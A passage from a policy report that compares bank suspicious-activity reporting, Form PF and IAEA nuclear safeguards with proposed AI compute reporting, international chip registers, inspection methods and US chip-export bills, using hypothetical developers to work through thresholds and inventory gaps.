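About 1,400 users answered a FinCEN survey, and roughly nine in ten said the data was valuable. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. BuzzFeed News, which obtained thousands of leaked SARs, reported in 2020 that its sources believed officials never read most of them. It also cited a GAO finding that few local police departments used the information. The claim about unread reports is secondhand, but no official count contradicts it.

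### Why banks report so much

Banks have good reason to file when in doubt. Let p be the chance that a transaction is criminal, F the penalty the bank expects if it stays silent about a crime, and c the cost of filing. A bank that compares costs will file whenever

p × F > c, or p > c ÷ F

If a report takes $100 of staff time and the expected penalty for failing to report a crime is $100,000, a bank saves money on average by filing whenever it sees more than one chance in a thousand of a crime. About 999 in 1,000 of its weakest reports will then involve no crime. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025 under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these reports. Filing also protects the bank. According to BuzzFeed News, a bank can report a transaction, process it anyway and keep the fee with little risk of prosecution.

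Some evidence suggests that banks do behave this way. A former tax investigator writing for the law firm Adams and Reese recalls that many SARs he saw were based largely on cash activity and dollar thresholds, despite the bankers' good-faith effort. The number of SARs rose by about 12% in three years, which fits defensive filing but also fits a rise in fraud. Regulators seem to accept that there is a problem. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks on whether their controls work overall, and acknowledged that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). That should lower the penalty banks expect for missing a transaction in good faith. The proposal does not cover the SAR rules, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

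Precise reporting requirements can also cause overload. Firms must file a currency transaction report, an itemised form that requires no judgement, whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that firms filed about 167 million of them in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened only 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal. That figure excludes most use within agencies that download the data. When GAO included logs from agencies' internal systems, it found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

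The main reason for so many reports is the threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. With that adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year. Filers also told GAO that some fields were hard to complete, and some agencies said they rarely used those fields.

Investigators cope partly by sorting reports. The IRS leads or takes part in review teams in 94 federal judicial districts. These teams meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency. A small regulator with no network of investigators would have nobody to pass its reports to.

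### How far the lessons carry over to AI

A catch-all reporting duty alone is unlikely to overwhelm an AI regulator. FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 financial firms and other filers, whereas the highest official estimate for the US proposal on training runs was 15 companies. If each company volunteered one report a week, the office would receive 780 a year, which a few specialists could read in full. Officials who can read every report and call its author also have much less need for standard fields, which weakens one argument for itemised forms.

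Regulators could again receive too many reports, however, if lawmakers required companies to report the wrong things. Suppose Calder's customers run 10 million agent sessions a day and its monitors flag one in 10,000 as suspicious. If Calder had to report every suspicious session, it would file 1,000 reports a day, mostly false alarms. Requiring it to report only patterns or confirmed incidents would avoid this, but Calder would then decide what counted as a pattern.

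Banks' incentives are a poor guide to how developers would behave under a catch-all duty, because a SAR is usually about a customer, while a developer would often be reporting on itself and might set off an inquiry. Suppose one report in ten leads to an inquiry that costs Calder $500,000. The expected cost of filing is then about $50,000 instead of $100. If the expected penalty for staying silent about a real danger is still $100,000, Calder would file only when it thought the danger was more likely than not to be real, whereas a bank would file at one chance in a thousand. Calder would therefore not report most of what worries its engineers.

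The safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues propose would make filing less risky, and a larger penalty for not filing would make silence less attractive. In AI, the closer equivalents of a suspicious activity report are reports about someone else, such as a cloud provider's report on a customer's training run or a developer's report on a user who keeps asking how to grow a pathogen. Duties to file these reports are the most likely to produce defensive over-reporting.

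The way supervisors total the figures in Form PF would work only partly for AI. An office could add up operations, chips and megawatts much as it would dollars, and so measure how much computing power the industry has and who controls it. But danger has no unit comparable to a dollar of debt. If two developers each train a model with 10^26 operations, nobody can add the two risks together, and a larger model may well be safer than a smaller one.

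A financial regulator watching for a market collapse can tolerate missing 6% of assets, because small funds rarely bring down the system, but an AI regulator that received forms for 94% of all training compute could still miss a small model like Heron Mini. The comparison with finance works best for questions about capacity, such as where the large clusters are, and worst for questions about what one model might do.

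An AI regulator would also have fewer outside records to check reports against. Lenders to hedge funds keep their own accounts of each loan, and Form PF requires advisers to give details of their significant counterparties, so an official can compare an adviser's report with the lender's records. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's report of a rented cluster with the cloud company, but not its report of internal use.

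SEC staff can publish statistics on thousands of funds without exposing any of them, but an AI office would have few filers, so its totals could reveal individual companies' figures. If only two developers reported their computing power and the office published the total, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's exactly. With three, any two could pool their figures to work out the third's. The office would therefore have to publish less than the SEC does, or publish vaguer figures.

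Two features of the financial schemes would transfer well to AI. The first is that many firms file a short public form and a few file a long confidential one. No AI regulator can now say what share of its country's computing power lies above its threshold, because none has an equivalent of Form ADV, the public form. A one-page yearly filing from companies that don't have to file the long form, such as Birch, would show officials what the long form missed. The second feature is regular review of thresholds. The SEC proposes that its staff review every Form PF threshold about every five years, although an AI threshold would need review far more often.

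The other is a way to ask every firm the same question. When investigators have credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, FinCEN can ask financial firms whether they hold accounts for named suspects. In 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 subjects, to nearly 14,000 firms, and received 64,259 positive responses, about 60 per request. After an intrusion like the one at the Buffalo hospitals, an AI office could similarly ask every developer and cloud provider whether a particular account had been active on its systems, or whether it stored files matching the hash of a stolen model. Banks can answer such requests because they keep searchable records of their customers. Developers and cloud companies would need comparable records of accounts and stored weights before the first request arrived.

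## Nuclear safeguards and proposals to declare AI chips

Financial supervisors mostly compare one firm's records with another's, while nuclear inspectors also check the material itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has relied on itemised declarations since the 1970s. In 1991 it discovered that a country could leave a lot out of its declaration. Many recent proposals for an international agreement on AI borrow the IAEA's methods to keep track of chips.

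### Accounting for nuclear material

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the agreement covers all the nuclear material in the country. The government submits an opening inventory and then reports changes to it, one accounting area at a time. Operators also take stock regularly, usually once a year, and the government reports the result:

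unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg, ships 140 kg and measures 405 kg at the end. Then 5 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it.

The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. A 5 kg gap in plutonium is below that amount, but two such gaps in consecutive years would together exceed it. The agency also aims to detect a diversion before the country could finish a weapon, so its goal is to do so within one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

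Inspectors audit the plant's books, count and weigh items, and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

Countries with very little nuclear material can put off most of these duties. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the IAEA's board narrowed this exemption in 2005, so that it suspends fewer duties and excludes countries with an existing or planned nuclear facility. The weakness of any such threshold is that the country itself reports how much material it has.

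### What Iraq left out

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited the facilities it had declared. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the IAEA worked facility by facility, and that the flaw in this approach became evident in 1991. Iraq could keep accurate books for its declared material while running a weapons programme elsewhere.

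After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. Other governments passed on information from overhead images, which led the inspectors to an army barracks holding equipment that Iraq had moved from Tarmiya, a uranium enrichment site. Iraq obstructed them, and the IAEA's director general flew in. On 7 July 1991 Iraq issued its third declaration, which disclosed previously hidden work on uranium conversion and enrichment. Documents inspectors found later showed that Iraq was also well advanced in designing a bomb.

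The material balance compares the material listed in a declaration with what inspectors measure, so it can test whether the declaration is correct. It can't test whether the declaration is complete, because material that was never recorded leaves no gap in the books. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, an inspector recalls that verification starts with a declaration, but that Iraq's was unreliable and information from third parties mattered too.

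The IAEA already had the legal right to check whether countries' declarations were complete, and its board reaffirmed this between 1991 and 1993. By the IAEA's own account, its system had only a limited ability to do so. A country's opening inventory is especially hard to check because there is no earlier balance to compare it with. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023). An agency checking a new member's inventory therefore has to work out what the country produced before it joined.

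### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which countries sign in addition to the basic agreement. It extends the declaration from nuclear material to related activities. A government must describe every building on a nuclear site, including offices and workshops that hold no uranium. It must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and its fuel-cycle research, including research that uses no nuclear material. It reports exports of specified equipment and confirms imports when the agency asks.

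The trade entries let inspectors check one country's declaration against another's. If one country reports selling equipment to another that has declared no use for it, the agency can ask where the equipment went. Inspectors can also visit declared sites at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium where a government says there has never been any.

The protocol is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that 132 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified one by September 2021. Iran began applying its protocol in 2016 and stopped in February 2021. For countries with both agreements, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use, and had done so for 72 countries at the end of 2020. This conclusion means only that the agency found no indication of undeclared material.

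### What a chip register would list

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in that they can be counted rather than weighed, so records should match the inventory exactly. They also come from few factories. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register that follows chips from fabrication to destruction with nuclear accounting, and describes such a register as feasible in the near term.

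*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a register of chip locations in seven. The most fully drafted is a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist. The register could also serve a milder agreement.

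Each government would list every cluster above a threshold within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certified that they had been destroyed, so that nobody could remove working chips from the register by reporting them as broken.

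Two other proposals start from the individual chip:

| Proposal | What the register lists | Smallest unit | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters, with location, chip types, numbers, serial numbers and connections | A cluster faster than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Staff and cameras on site, makers' sales records, surprise inspections |
| Belfield | Each transfer of an advanced chip, from factory to destruction | One chip | Random audits of makers, sellers and data centres |
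| Avellar and Grunewald | Serial number and owner of exported chips | One chip | Site visits, video, recall of random chips, signal timing |

Belfield would start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). If a chip went missing, the last company recorded as holding it would be responsible, which gives each seller a reason to check the next buyer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) want a register to enforce American export controls. They think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

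An agreement could also require governments to declare data centres, as the EU does for energy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues against this because more than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so most declared sites would be irrelevant. Some would house classified government networks, and inspectors would have to look for AI chips inside the declared sites anyway. These are good reasons to list chips, but a list of large sites would still help inspectors find undeclared chips.

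### Where to set the threshold

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, about the same as Calder's chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, monitoring or licensing would start at 16 H100s under Scher and colleagues' treaty, about 100 under *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and about 1,000 under Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The threshold in the American proposal was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

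An agency could choose a figure by adapting the idea of a significant quantity and asking how many chips could finish a forbidden run before the next update of the register. A chip like Calder's sustains 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 2.7 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^24 operations would therefore take about 370 chips in that time, and a run of 10^26 about 37,000.

Scher and colleagues set their limit much lower, partly so that developers can't easily split a run among many unlisted clusters. They estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. Few hobbyists own that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

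A low threshold is hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The result comes from a single small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But an agency that sets its threshold at 16 chips would rely mainly on paperwork and informants to find the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues accept this and would phase the register in, starting with clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day and reaching the smallest in the second year.

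### A declared inventory against the maker's sales

Suppose Birch's six American sites come under such an agreement. Birch declares 50,000 chips at each, 300,000 in all. Inspectors visit every site, count the chips, check all the serial numbers and find the declaration entirely correct.

Then they ask the manufacturer what it has sold to Birch:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold to Birch over three years | 331,000 |
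| Returned to the maker as faulty | −7,000 |
| Sold on, with the buyer's confirmation | −4,000 |
| Chips Birch should still have | 320,000 |
| Chips on Birch's register | −300,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 20,000 |

The gap is about 6% of Birch's chips, and inspectors could not have found it by visiting the six declared sites. At 30% of their maximum speed, 20,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two days and 10^26 in about 190 days. They would draw about 30 megawatts, so inspectors would know what size of site to look for.

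There may be an innocent explanation. The chips could be in a warehouse or on a ship, or a reseller may have recorded another customer's order under Birch's name. Serial numbers would help settle this, because the maker could identify the 20,000 missing chips and say where each was delivered. They would also stop Birch from trucking the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors.

Inspectors who don't have time to count every chip can take a random sample, as bank examiners do, but from the maker's list instead of Birch's. A sample of 50 of the 320,000 serial numbers on that list would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9375^50). If Birch had hidden only 100 chips, the chance would be less than 2%.

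Sales records have gaps too. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia sells partly through server builders and distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. If Birch had bought its hidden chips through a shell company, the chip maker's records wouldn't show them under Birch's name. An agency would have to add up the chips in every register and compare the total with the number the factories had made.

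The research group Epoch AI has done a rough version of this calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million, which would still be 50 times Birch's gap.

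Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, with foreign inspectors checking only samples. They expect even secret government projects to have bought their chips through traceable channels. Tracing is less certain for smuggled chips, and they estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

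### Checking that the chips are real

A serial number on a label is weak evidence that the equipment is genuine. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men replaced equipment they had already shipped with non-working replica servers that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

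Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check visitors' and guides' credentials in advance and test whether the machines work. They also propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recall random chips by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest US embassy or similar office, too little time to reliably bring them back from another country. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so an occasional recall would add little work.

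BIS has no register from which to pick the chips. It has records of what exporters shipped to each customer, but most customers don't have to keep logs of what they have now.

A trusted server can also check a chip's location remotely. It sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 400 km away if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less. Nvidia is developing such a system. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small for a chip maker. The method doesn't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, and an adversary who took control of a trusted server could fake the timings.

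### Objections to listing chips

A register of 20 million AI chips is no harder to run than a national register of cars, which answers the objection that there are too many chips to list. Belfield notes that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. Chips that makers have already sold are harder to register, especially those with small owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them access through the cloud instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. That would make a register much easier to keep, but universities and start-ups would depend on a few large companies for their computing.

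Cloud computing is another problem, because a list of owners, like the EU's energy reports, doesn't show who is renting the machines. If Birch rented its Norwegian chips to a military laboratory, the register would be correct but would omit the most important fact, who was using them. Belfield would add reports from cloud companies on large computing jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues (2025), considers ways to check the jobs themselves, including devices that monitor network traffic, power sensors, and rerunning part of a declared job. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors at every listed site until such methods are reliable. The IAEA already combines staff with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but AI computing is much harder to monitor than a sealed container.

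Governments and companies also worry about what a register would reveal. Belfield notes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. He proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring, which they can do without seeing what the chips are computing.

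The objection that a register would help an attacker is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips in a limited number of sites partly to let others disable them if a country breaks the agreement, so the register would also be a list of targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement, and they would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites. Declaring the addresses of the largest data centres would reveal little because satellites can already find them, but declaring the small military clusters that rival governments would most want to see would reveal much more.

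### American bills on chip location

The United States is closer to tracking AI chips abroad than to listing those at home. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require protection against the diversion of exported AI chips. The version introduced in May 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would require exported chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification" within 180 days of passage.

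The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a press release from a congressional committee that supports the bill, reports that it still requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't force companies to add tracking technology or remote shutdown, and that their existing security practices can count. Both accounts can be true if a company can verify a chip's location from its own records, but the government would then be relying on the same kind of paperwork that the Super Micro defendants allegedly set out to fake.

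The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, and require the department to write rules within a year on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user. Like banks filing suspicious activity reports, the companies would be reporting on their customers.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with few changes, to the annual defence package. The bill was not yet law.

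Officials are dealing with rented chips separately. Under the Commerce Department's November rule, an overseas data centre may need a licence even for chips it already has if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require licences for remote use of controlled chips when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

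Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, informants whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a $10 million fine, that would be $1 million to $3 million, which might persuade a reseller's employee to report a warehouse that doesn't appear in any company's records.
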